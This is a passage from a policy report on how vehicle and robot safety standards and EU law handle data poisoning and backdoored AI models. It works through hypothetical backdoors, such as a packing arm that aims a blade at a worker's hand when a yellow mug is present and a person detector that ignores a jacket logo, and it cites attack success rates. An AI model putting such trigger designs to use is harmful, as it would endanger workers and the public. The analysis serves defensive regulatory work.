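The Alliance's preferred alternative, measurable performance requirements, works badly against backdoors because a poisoned model could meet almost any requirement that testers could check. Rules about where data comes from and who can change it deal with the cause, and some of them can also be fairly objective. For example, an authority can check whether a manufacturer has recorded the source of each dataset and each set of pretrained weights without judging the company's safety culture. The record wouldn't prove that the data was clean, but the authority could use it to decide where to ask questions.

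In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a middle course, an AI management system alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would regulate how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors its vehicles, but would not set technical requirements for the models. The proposal follows standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI in organisations.

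This would improve on Regulation 155's treatment of poisoning, because an auditor would have an explicit reason to ask about the history of the training data. How much it helped would depend on what the auditor asked, since a company with an orderly procedure for labelling images could still employ a dishonest annotator.

The Dutch proposal also aims to avoid new approvals when a manufacturer updates a model. That would save a lot of work for companies that retrain often, but each retraining is a new chance for poisoned recordings to get in. Another paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer releases it under Regulation 156. The new validation could miss a backdoor for the same reasons as the original tests, but it would at least give an assessor a chance to ask what data the manufacturer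 had added.

### End-to-end models and planned amendments

In October 2026, Japan proposed that experts examine end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. The experts would identify the main issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements and then consider amendments. Japan's paper lists advantages of these systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It also describes the difficulty of explaining the model's decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of a crash.

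All three difficulties would make a backdoor harder to investigate. In a conventional system, engineers can check the lane boundaries the perception network reported and see that they were wrong. An end-to-end model may produce only a path or a steering command. Using fewer detailed maps also removes one independent check that the car is still in its lane.

Two other ideas from October could help with poisoned components, although neither mentions them. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency are considering whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle. An authority could then question the supplier directly, as with the UK's similar idea for Regulation 155. The UK's paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

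GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would suit a backdoor, because every car running the same model has the same weakness. If several cars swerved beside similar posts in one evening, the manufacturer could switch off the automated system remotely before anyone knew the cause. It would need to decide in advance how many unexplained swerves justify a shutdown.

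WP.29 had no finished AI text to adopt at its 200th session in November 2026 because the AI group's reference document was not yet due. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that will develop amendments to the ADS rules meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December and has a report on the WP.29 session on its agenda. The AI group plans to meet in Washington in late January. It must submit its document 12 weeks before WP.29's June 2027 session, so it has until about March to decide what to recommend against data poisoning.

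## Safety standards for industrial, service and humanoid robots

Robot standards rely less than vehicle standards on predicting what a learned component will do. In a factory, a separate safety system stops a robot arm that moves too fast, pushes too hard or gets too close to a person. Like the steering limiter in the lane-keeping example, this system works whatever causes the unsafe behavior. It helps much less when the danger is a sharp tool moving slowly, or when the robot is a humanoid that falls over when it loses power.

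### Safety functions outside the task program

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with tools, workpieces and guards into a working installation. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. One large change is that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Safety functions are protective functions that engineers build and test to a set level of reliability.

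The simplest safety function is the emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button. Other functions stop the robot automatically if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a permitted space. Two more let people work close to a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the robot as they approach. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. ISO first described both methods in detail in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since moved most of its content into Part 2.

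None of these functions depends on the robot's intended task. The safety system will stop the arm at the limit whatever movement a policy commands.

Hartmann and colleagues report that safety functions in most robots must reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one failure in 500 years. Small, slow robots, known as Class I, only have to reach level b, which allows up to ten times as many failures. A Class I arm must weigh no more than 10 kg, push with no more than 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s.

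The policy needs no performance level as long as no safety function depends on it. But if an integrator uses a neural network to detect people for separation monitoring, a safety function does depend on a learned component. If an attacker poisoned that network to overlook anyone in a certain jacket, the arm would keep moving towards them, however reliable the electronics were.

### Cybersecurity and learned control in the 2025 editions

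The 2011 editions didn't cover cybersecurity. Part 1 now requires the robot maker to assess cyber threats. If a threat could create a safety risk, the maker must secure the robot's communication interfaces, authenticate users and use encrypted protocols. Part 2 also requires the integrator to assess threats and to prevent unauthorised access to the controls. Both must explain their security measures to the user. The foreword to Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), limits the new requirements to cybersecurity that affects robot safety, so they would not cover the theft of production data.

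Hartmann and colleagues explain the new clauses by pointing to intruders who might reprogram a robot remotely or switch off its safety functions, but a supplier of a poisoned policy doesn't have to break in. Even a team that included poisoning in its threat assessment might conclude that the safety functions already covered the risk.

The new editions also call for checksums on safety function settings, so an engineer can tell whether somebody has raised a speed limit. These checksums cover the limits placed on a policy but not its weights.

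Neither part seems to set requirements for learned control. Their contents lists don't mention AI, machine learning or training data, and Hartmann and colleagues describe no such requirement. The closest provision is in Part 2, published in the UK as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which treats the task program as part of the robot application. Because a learned policy does the job of a task program, an integrator could reasonably treat new weights as a change to the application and repeat the risk assessment. Part 2 covers intended use and misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, but a hidden trigger would rarely fall into either category.

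### What IEC 62443 adds

ISO 10218 gives fairly little guidance on how to do the security work. A contributor to the revision writes in ELE Times that the standard refers readers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on security for machine safety systems, which in turn refers to the IEC 62443 series. The contributor would have liked more emphasis on complying with IEC 62443 itself.

IEC 62443 covers security for industrial control systems and has separate parts for plant owners, integrators and product suppliers. Integrators divide an installation into zones, control the connections between them, and choose a target security level from 1 to 4 for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with large resources. A robot's safety controller could sit in a stricter zone than the computer that runs its policy. An intruder who took over the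 policy computer would still have to get past the stricter zone's protections to change the robot's speed limit.

Part 4-1 is the most relevant to poisoning because it covers how suppliers develop their products. A supplier must analyse threats, protect its development environment, manage the security risks of components from other companies, test the product and handle flaws found later. A company that trains robot policies could apply this process to its training servers, pretrained weights and purchased demonstrations. This would make it harder for an intruder to alter the data and might lead the company to ask where its weights came from.

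But the process is designed for software and hardware, and a set of recorded arm movements may not count as a component. Certification to Part 4-1 would be only weak evidence that a particular policy has no backdoor, as would a supplier's record of capability under ISO/SAE 21434.

### A packing arm with a blade

Suppose a small robot arm cuts the tape on boxes at a bench where somebody works beside it. An outside company trained the arm's policy, and a few of the training demonstrations were poisoned. The integrator never tested the arm with a yellow mug in view. When one is on the bench, the policy moves the blade to where the worker usually rests a hand. The arm moves at 200 mm/s and pushes with at most 40 N, both within the Class I limits.

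A force limit gives little protection against a blade, because a blade concentrates the force on a small area. If a robot arm pushes with 40 N through a padded surface of 1 cm², the pressure is 0.4 N/mm². The same force through a blade edge 10 mm long and 0.1 mm wide produces 40 N/mm², 100 times as much. Shape also matters for much blunter objects. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites impact thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 272 N for a cylinder and 168 N for a wedge. It also notes that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature.

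ISO 10218-2 has requirements on the shape and surfaces of tools, and an informative annex lists pressure and force limits for 29 areas of the body. An integrator who assumed that the blade could touch the worker would find that the contact pressure far exceeded these limits. But an integrator could easily make the mistake of measuring contact only with the arm's padded links, because the policy kept the blade over the box in thousands of test cycles. The worker's safety would then depend on the policy keeping the blade away from the worker.

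| Safety function | Harm it prevents | Harm it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A cut, if somebody sees the blade coming and reaches the button | A cut to a worker who is looking away |
| Speed limit | A fast swing of the blade | A slow cut |
| Force limit | Crushing and hard blows | A cut with little force |
| Limit on the arm's space | Any contact outside that space | A cut to a hand inside it |
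| Separation monitoring | A cut to anyone the sensors detect in time | Harm from a blade the arm has left behind |

If the worker's hand is 40 cm from the blade, the arm takes two seconds to reach the hand. An attentive worker could pull away or press the button in that time, but one reading a label might do neither.

Separation monitoring is much more reliable here, provided it uses sensors that the attacker hasn't compromised. In simplified form, the arm must begin to stop when the nearest person is within a distance

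$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s+A$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the arm, $t_r$ is the safety system's reaction time, $t_s$ is the braking time, $d_s$ is the braking distance, and $A$ allows for sensor error and outstretched hands. Take a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking time of 0.2 seconds and an allowance of 20 cm. At 200 mm/s the arm covers 2 cm before braking and about 2 cm during it, so $S$ is about 72 cm.

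The backdoor can't defeat this calculation, because it doesn't depend on where the policy directs the arm. But a person working at the same bench is nearly always within 72 cm, so the arm would rarely move. An integrator would be tempted to use force limiting instead, the safety function that protects least against a blade.

A better and inexpensive answer is to restrict the blade. The integrator could limit its movement to the space over the box and install a light curtain that stops the arm when a hand enters that space. A spring-loaded guard could also cover the edge whenever it isn't pressed flat against cardboard.

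The arm could still cause harm while obeying every limit on speed, force and distance. With nobody nearby, it could slice the goods inside a box, or drop the blade into a box that the next machine then seals. The injury would happen later, when a customer opened the parcel. A sensor that stops the line when the blade is missing from its holder would catch the dropped blade, but the integrator would have to anticipate the need for one.

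### Tests of learned policies against the standards

No published study seems to have run a backdoored policy on a robot arm with certified safety functions and measured the harm those functions failed to prevent. Two recent studies use limits from ISO/TS 15066 to evaluate learned policies, but neither tests a backdoor.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, attacked two policies trained without tampering by altering the camera images the policies received while running. They counted an attack as successful only if it broke a safety rule, because a robot that stalls may not endanger anyone. Their most serious category covers robots with dangerous tools, such as knives and welding torches, that come too close to people. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time in this category, 67% in one based mainly on excessive speed and 50% in the least serious category.

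These results make the packing example more plausible, since they show that a policy's normal range of movements can include dangerous ones. But the benchmark scores the policy's actions, so the results don't show that the safety functions would fail. A separation monitor could stop many of these movements before the tool reached anyone.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 learned policies in simulation without any attack. It checked each run against up to eight kinds of limit, including a 200 N limit on contact force as a stand-in for those in ISO/TS 15066. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one, depending on the policy.

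Many of these violations would not injure anyone. Pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm counts as a violation, for example, and the scenes contained no people. Fan and colleagues say that their limits are not thresholds for certifying hardware. The results still matter for backdoors, because an engineer who regularly sees a clean policy bump into things has little reason to suspect sabotage when a poisoned one does the same.

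Fan and colleagues raised one policy's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8% by training it further on their safety labels. An integrator still couldn't replace a safety function with such a policy, because about one run in eleven broke a limit and the tests would not have included an attacker's trigger. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes the conflict between flexible learned behaviour and deterministic safety certification as one of the main barriers to using these models in industry.

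### Service robots and ISO 13482

ISO 10218 assumes that only working adults come near the robot, and it excludes household robots and service robots that the public can approach. ISO 13482 covers many of these. Its current edition dates from 2014, and ISO had registered the final draft of a revision for formal approval by June 2026.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), applies to service robots that travel at up to 20 km/h in homes and businesses. It excludes some robots, including medical robots, toys and robot lawn mowers. Its safety functions resemble those for industrial arms and include stopping, speed control, force control and limits on where the robot can go. A normative annex sets performance requirements for these functions.

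Unlike the contents lists of ISO 10218, the draft's contents list has a heading on "autonomous decisions and actions", with subheadings on safe design, safeguards, user information and testing. A learned policy that picks up a knife instead of a spoon would fit naturally under this heading. None of the headings refers to training data, so a manufacturer would probably treat a wrong decision as an error to test for.

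The revision also adds clauses on cybersecurity and data privacy. Their headings mention access privileges and "stability of operation", which suggests that they address intruders and disruption, as ISO 10218 does. A household robot that arrived with a poisoned policy could still meet such requirements.

Independent limits are harder to set in a home. A kitchen has no light curtain, no integrator to assess where people stand, and nobody to remove objects that could trigger a backdoor, such as a yellow mug. Children and elderly people may also be more easily hurt, and the draft warns manufacturers to consider whether the figures in some of the standards it cites are suitable for these groups.

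### Humanoids and the missing safe stop

An industrial arm is usually safe without power because its brakes hold it still, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. The humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires a working balance controller.

The fall can be much more dangerous than the movements that ISO 10218 limits. If a rigid body of height $L$ tips over from upright without its feet slipping, its top hits the ground at

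$$v=\sqrt{3gL}$$

For a robot 1.3 metres tall, this is about 6.2 m/s, or roughly 25 times the Class I speed limit. A real humanoid bends at its joints and may break its fall, so the figure is only a guide. But if the robot were holding the packing blade, the fall alone could carry the blade into somebody more than a metre away.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a small cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. If somebody crossed a light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless command to the robot, which then tried to come to a balanced standstill. The team used certified components up to the point where the command left the controller. After that, the stop depended on the robot's ordinary onboard computer and its balancing policy, neither of which has a safety rating.

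In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the parts that detect the emergency and decide to stop have a combined rate of about 6 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers can also calculate a failure rate for the last step, a pair of switches that cut the power. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the balancing policy that a humanoid relies on to stop, so its stop as a whole has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

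Backdoors are more serious in a humanoid that has to balance, because cutting its power makes it fall. If an attacker poisoned only the policy that moves the arms, a stop command sent directly to a separate balance controller might still work. But if the attacker poisoned the balancing policy, that command could also make the robot fall.

A poisoned arm policy could also defeat the stop indirectly, by making the humanoid lean so far forward with a heavy box that even an uncompromised balance controller couldn't recover when somebody pressed the button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the set of positions from which a robot can still stop safely, and a learned monitor that estimates whether the robot is in that set, with the aim of intervening before it leaves. Such a monitor could limit the damage from a poisoned arm policy if the attacker had no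 access to the monitor's training.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a single stopping policy trained for a robot model, whatever task the robot is doing. The policy brought a Unitree G1 to a stable stand in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated trials, which began from movements outside its training data. A robot that stopped once an hour and failed 3.6% of the time would fail 36,000 times as often as performance level d allows. The trials may have been harder than factory work, so the real difference could be smaller. Keeping the stopping policy separate from the task policy is a sensible defense against a poisoned task policy. But every robot of that model would then share one stopping policy, which would make that policy an attractive target.

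Walking also weakens the limits that protected the worker at the packing bench. An arm bolted to the bench can reach only people nearby, but a humanoid can carry the blade to another part of the building. Ding and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the robot in a partly enclosed cell, which is a good precaution but removes much of the benefit of a robot that can walk.

No finished safety standard covers industrial robots that balance actively. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, says most robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. According to the proposal that ISO members considered for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

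ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication would come around mid-2028. In June 2026 the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft out for consultation. Its published scope covers foreseeable misuse but doesn't mention learned control or cybersecurity, although the draft itself may address them. A separate Part 2, for integrators, is still to come and would most naturally contain the requirements on a humanoid's tools and the people around it.

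## EU law on machinery and AI: corruption, data poisoning and model poisoning

The robot standards are voluntary, but robots sold in the EU must also meet EU law. The EU AI Act goes further than the UN vehicle regulations by listing data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that developers of high-risk AI systems must address. However, this rule has never applied directly to type-approved cars, and amendments made in July 2026 mean that it won't apply directly to machinery either. For now, a carmaker or robot maker that bought a poisoned vision model would have to look to other laws.

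### What Article 15(5) requires

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take technical measures against data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training dataset, and model poisoning, which is manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". In the lane-keeping example, altered steering labels would be data poisoning and tampered pretrained weights would be model poisoning.

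*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that developers must assess components individually, including training data and pretrained parts. A supplier couldn't comply just by testing the finished model. But the Act accepts some remaining risk, because nobody can anticipate every attack. A supplier that had checked a sensible sample of labels and traced its pretrained weights might therefore comply even if it missed a backdoor.

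The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this difference may reflect how little control a developer has over attackers. Which duty applies to a wrong steering label would therefore depend on whether the annotator mislabelled it by mistake or on purpose. A supplier that finds such a label often can't tell which happened, so it has good reason to investigate both possibilities.

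The Act requires both technical and organisational measures against accidental errors, but mentions only technical solutions for attacks. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether it implies organisational measures for attacks too. This matters for poisoning because some of the best precautions, such as having a second person review labels, are organisational.

A supplier could also argue that a dishonest annotator is not one of the "unauthorised third parties", because annotators have permission to edit labels. That would be a strange result, since the Act lists data poisoning without limiting who does it, and permission to label images does not cover deliberately mislabelling them.

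### Cars under the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, the high-risk requirements apply directly. For products covered by Section B, which includes the vehicle approval laws, most of the Act doesn't apply, and the EU has to add the requirements through later rules for each sector.

The European Commission's *Article 107* covers the general law on vehicle approval, and its *Article 109* covers the law on vehicle safety. When the Commission adopts certain further rules under either law, it must take the requirements for high-risk AI "into account" for AI safety components. It has no deadline for doing so, and it could consider data poisoning and decide that the existing approval process already covers it. Until it acts, carmakers must meet the cybersecurity and software update requirements in UN Regulations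 155 and 156.

A lane-keeping model that can steer a car into oncoming traffic is clearly a safety component, though a carmaker might argue that lane keeping is a convenience. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience, but still counts any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component.

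### What the 2026 amendments changed for robots

Robots are machinery, which was originally in Section A, so Article 15(5) would have applied directly to high-risk AI in robots. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. KAN, which represents German occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes this change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as presented at short notice and contentious for a long time.

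EU law still treats robots more firmly than cars. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 15, and provide a consistent level of protection.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force and machinery moves to Section B |
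| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to products in Section A (originally August 2027), and the new machinery requirements must apply by this date |

Robot makers could therefore spend about 18 months under the Machinery Regulation without an explicit duty to deal with poisoned training data. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) criticises this gap. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

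The move to Section B caused at most part of the delay, since the high-risk rules for toys and lifts also won't apply until August 2028. But it made the content of the rules less certain. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the requirements to machines.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. This could help a robot maker find out how its supplier trained a purchased model, but the requirement may not carry over to machinery because Article 25 isn't among the articles that the machinery requirements must reflect. Even where it applies, it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models, so a public repository could often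 provide image-recognition weights without such an agreement.

### Protection against corruption

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers robot arms, mobile warehouse robots and forklifts. It excludes cars and lorries that come under EU vehicle approval, along with their parts, but it covers machinery mounted on them, such as a robot arm on the back of a lorry.

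Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The table applies these sections to the packing arm with a blade, whose poisoned policy moves it towards the worker's hand when a yellow mug is on the bench.

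| Requirement | Effect on the poisoned packing arm |
|---|---|
| Protect critical software and data from corruption | Makes it harder to alter the policy inside the robot, but may not cover the training demonstrations |
| Collect evidence of changes to the software | Records the installation of the poisoned policy, but as a legitimate change |
| Withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts | Could require protection against a backdoor, if the maker should have foreseen one |
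| Prevent errors in the control logic from creating hazards | Could require a blade guard or light curtain, whatever caused the error |
| Keep a self-evolving system within its defined task and movement space | Could require a limit on where the blade goes, if the policy counts as self-evolving |

It's debatable whether corruption includes data poisoning. If a robot uses a learned component to detect people, the component's training data is critical to safety, and someone who intentionally alters that data has corrupted it in the ordinary sense of the word. But the rest of section 1.1.9 deals with connections to the machine, hardware that transmits data, and software installed on the machine. An assessor could easily conclude that the section covers the finished weights but not the training images. Under that reading, a manufacturer that signed the weights and recorded every change would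 comply, even if the model had a backdoor from the start.

Section 1.2.1 is more promising because it concerns what the control system does. If a robot maker should have foreseen a backdoor, it has to make sure that triggering it can't lead to an injury. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Researchers have been publishing attacks on robot policies since 2025, so a manufacturer would have some difficulty arguing that an attack was unforeseeable.

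If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet one of the regulation's requirements fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. For example, a manufacturer that can't rule out a backdoor in a robot with a blade can still fit a guard over the blade.

### Self-evolving behaviour and outside assessment

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise as this behaviour evolves as intended. The machine must also be correctable at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. Such a record could show that a person detector had reported an empty aisle just before a robot hit somebody, although it might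 not include the camera image that would reveal the trigger.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another is machines with such systems built in. A person detector could fall into these categories, but an ordinary policy that packs boxes wouldn't, because it doesn't perform a safety function.

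The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it keeps learning after sale, so a person detector that a supplier trained once and then froze wouldn't qualify. Cristal Standards (2025), an industry source with no official authority, supports a broader reading that includes behaviour learned during training.

The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the broad one better fits the reason for outside assessment, since a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning. Exempting frozen models makes little sense for poisoning in particular, because all the attacks on robot policies described earlier work on models that have finished training.

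The choice also affects whether the future rules on poisoning will apply. Under the AI Act, a safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment on health or safety grounds. The new machinery requirements will cover only high-risk AI. If a frozen person detector doesn't count as self-evolving, and nothing else about the robot requires outside assessment, the detector could be subject to neither the assessment nor the duty to address data poisoning. IBF Solutions, which sells product compliance software, reports that the EU's expert group on machinery has discussed when AI in machines should count as high-risk. The Commission could settle this in its delegated acts or guidance.

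An outside assessor would be unlikely to find a hidden trigger, but could ask where the training images and pretrained weights came from.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including most modern robots. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 under the adopted timetable, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

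A robot maker must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. It must also take care when using third-party components, including open-source ones, and keep a list of the software components in its product. These duties give it a reason to check who made its pretrained weights, but are less likely to make it check the training images, because the images aren't part of the finished robot.

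The Act's recitals mention data poisoning as a factor in assessing the risks of high-risk AI products. Recitals explain a law's purpose and aren't strictly binding, as Nolte and colleagues note. Another recital, in the text published by the Council of the EU, calls for Commission guidance on the Act's scope, particularly on remote data processing. Such guidance could help a company whose robot sends camera images to a server for analysis.

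An unknown backdoor wouldn't breach the ban on known vulnerabilities. If somebody discovered it, the robot maker would have to deal with it and tell whoever made the affected component. If the maker learned that attackers were already exploiting the backdoor, it would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, but this deadline helps only if somebody realises that an accident was an attack.

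The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to products covered by the EU's vehicle safety law, because that law already imposes cybersecurity requirements through UN Regulation 155. This avoids two sets of rules for the same car, but it also means carmakers aren't bound by the Act's more specific duties on components.

### Harmonised standards

EU laws like these leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Products that meet these officially listed standards are presumed to comply with the law. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked European standards bodies to deliver specifications on AI robustness and cybersecurity by 30 April 2025.

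The work is well behind that schedule. IBF Solutions reports that the first standard listed under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management systems, on 14 October 2026. The draft prEN 18282 covers the cybersecurity of AI systems and is the natural place for technical requirements on data poisoning. IBF Solutions doesn't mention a listing for it in its account, last updated on 11 November.

A good standard on AI cybersecurity would have to turn "where appropriate" into tasks that an assessor can check. It could specify how to choose a sample of labels for review, what records a developer needs for pretrained weights, and when the developer should test for backdoors. It could also state whether it covers dishonest annotators and other insiders.

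EN 50742 covers the protection of machinery against corruption. According to IBF Solutions, it offers a way to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation. The standard concentrates on preventing outsiders from interfering with a machine's control and safety functions, so, like the security clauses of ISO 10218, it would do little against a policy that was already poisoned when the manufacturer installed it.

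Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, robot makers can use those listed under the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They have a point, because a listed standard gives a presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. The Commission has until August 2028 to put those requirements in place, and until it does, following a good standard is mainly voluntary.

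### One poisoned model, two buyers

Suppose a supplier trains a camera model to detect people, but somebody has poisoned the training data so that the model overlooks anyone wearing a jacket with a certain logo. A carmaker uses the model for automatic emergency braking, and a robot maker uses it to stop a mobile warehouse robot when somebody is in the way. The supplier trains the model only once, and it doesn't learn after sale.

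| | Carmaker | Robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety law | EU vehicle approval | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 |
| Check before sale | An approval authority, in every case | An outside body if the model counts as self-evolving; otherwise possibly only the maker |
| Current cybersecurity duty | UN Regulation 155 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Cybersecurity duties to come | None with a fixed date | Protection against corruption from January 2027, most of the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 |
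| Explicit duty on data poisoning | Only if the Commission adds one to the vehicle rules | By August 2028, if the model is high-risk |

In December 2026 the carmaker has stricter duties than the robot maker. It must satisfy an approval authority under Regulation 155 before it can sell the car, whereas the robot maker may not have to satisfy any outside body.

By August 2028, the robot maker could have a clearer duty than the carmaker. If its model is high-risk and the delegated acts follow Article 15(5) closely, the robot maker will have to consider poisoned data and poisoned pretrained weights explicitly. The carmaker's duty will still depend on whether somebody recognises poisoning as a relevant risk, unless the Commission has changed the vehicle rules by then.

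The supplier's legal duties also depend on the customer. Under the Machinery Regulation, software can itself be a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and the machine can work without it. A supplier that sold the person detector this way would count as a manufacturer and have to carry out its own risk assessment. If it designed the same detector for a car, the Machinery Regulation wouldn't apply, and the carmaker would have to get the equivalent information through its contract with the supplier.

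If the warehouse robot hit somebody and investigators found the backdoor, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the robot maker to inform the supplier. The supplier could then warn the carmaker, whose cars would fail to detect people wearing the same jacket. The Act's duties don't extend to the model in the cars, so a sensible carmaker would require such warnings in its purchase contract.

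## Security guidance that names poisoning, and tests for backdoors

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act calls for measures against data poisoning but doesn't specify them. Voluntary guidance from security agencies and standards bodies is more concrete, mostly advising developers to keep records, protect their data and consider poisoning when they assess threats. A supplier could do all of this and still release the lane-keeping model with its planted trigger. Researchers have also developed direct tests for backdoors, but most of these suit a traffic-sign classifier better than a steering policy or a robot arm.

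### Germany's audit guideline

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body with the same initials) said at an ENISA conference that the important automotive regulations largely lacked AI-specific features (BSI, 2023). It planned to write guidelines for particular uses of AI and draw on them when contributing to standards and regulation.

In January 2025, BSI brought its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the document under an agenda item for exchanging views, so the guidelines place no duty on carmakers.

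BSI had already tried both steps named in the title, derivation and evaluation, in a project with the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes that project as a first step towards a technical guideline. It also warns that testing may not reveal a trigger planted in traffic-sign data. The project shows how such an audit could work, though the 2025 guideline may set different requirements.

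*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) derives 50 requirements by selecting the parts of existing safety and security standards that are relevant to AI and rewording them. For example, ISO 26262 recommends comparing a system with the design model behind it. The paper turns this into a requirement to explain a neural network's decisions. It also grades each requirement for the four ASIL risk levels and specifies whether an auditor should check it by measurement, by reviewing evidence, or both.

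For a trial audit, the team considered ten uses of AI in cars. Lane keeping was among the final three. It was highly relevant to safety, and the team rated attacks on it as simple to carry out. But they chose traffic sign recognition because that system was easier to build and audit. They trained a classifier on a public dataset of German traffic signs and checked it against three requirements.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Could a backdoored classifier pass? |
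|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | Failed, with about 79% | Yes, if it coped with rain and no test image had the trigger |
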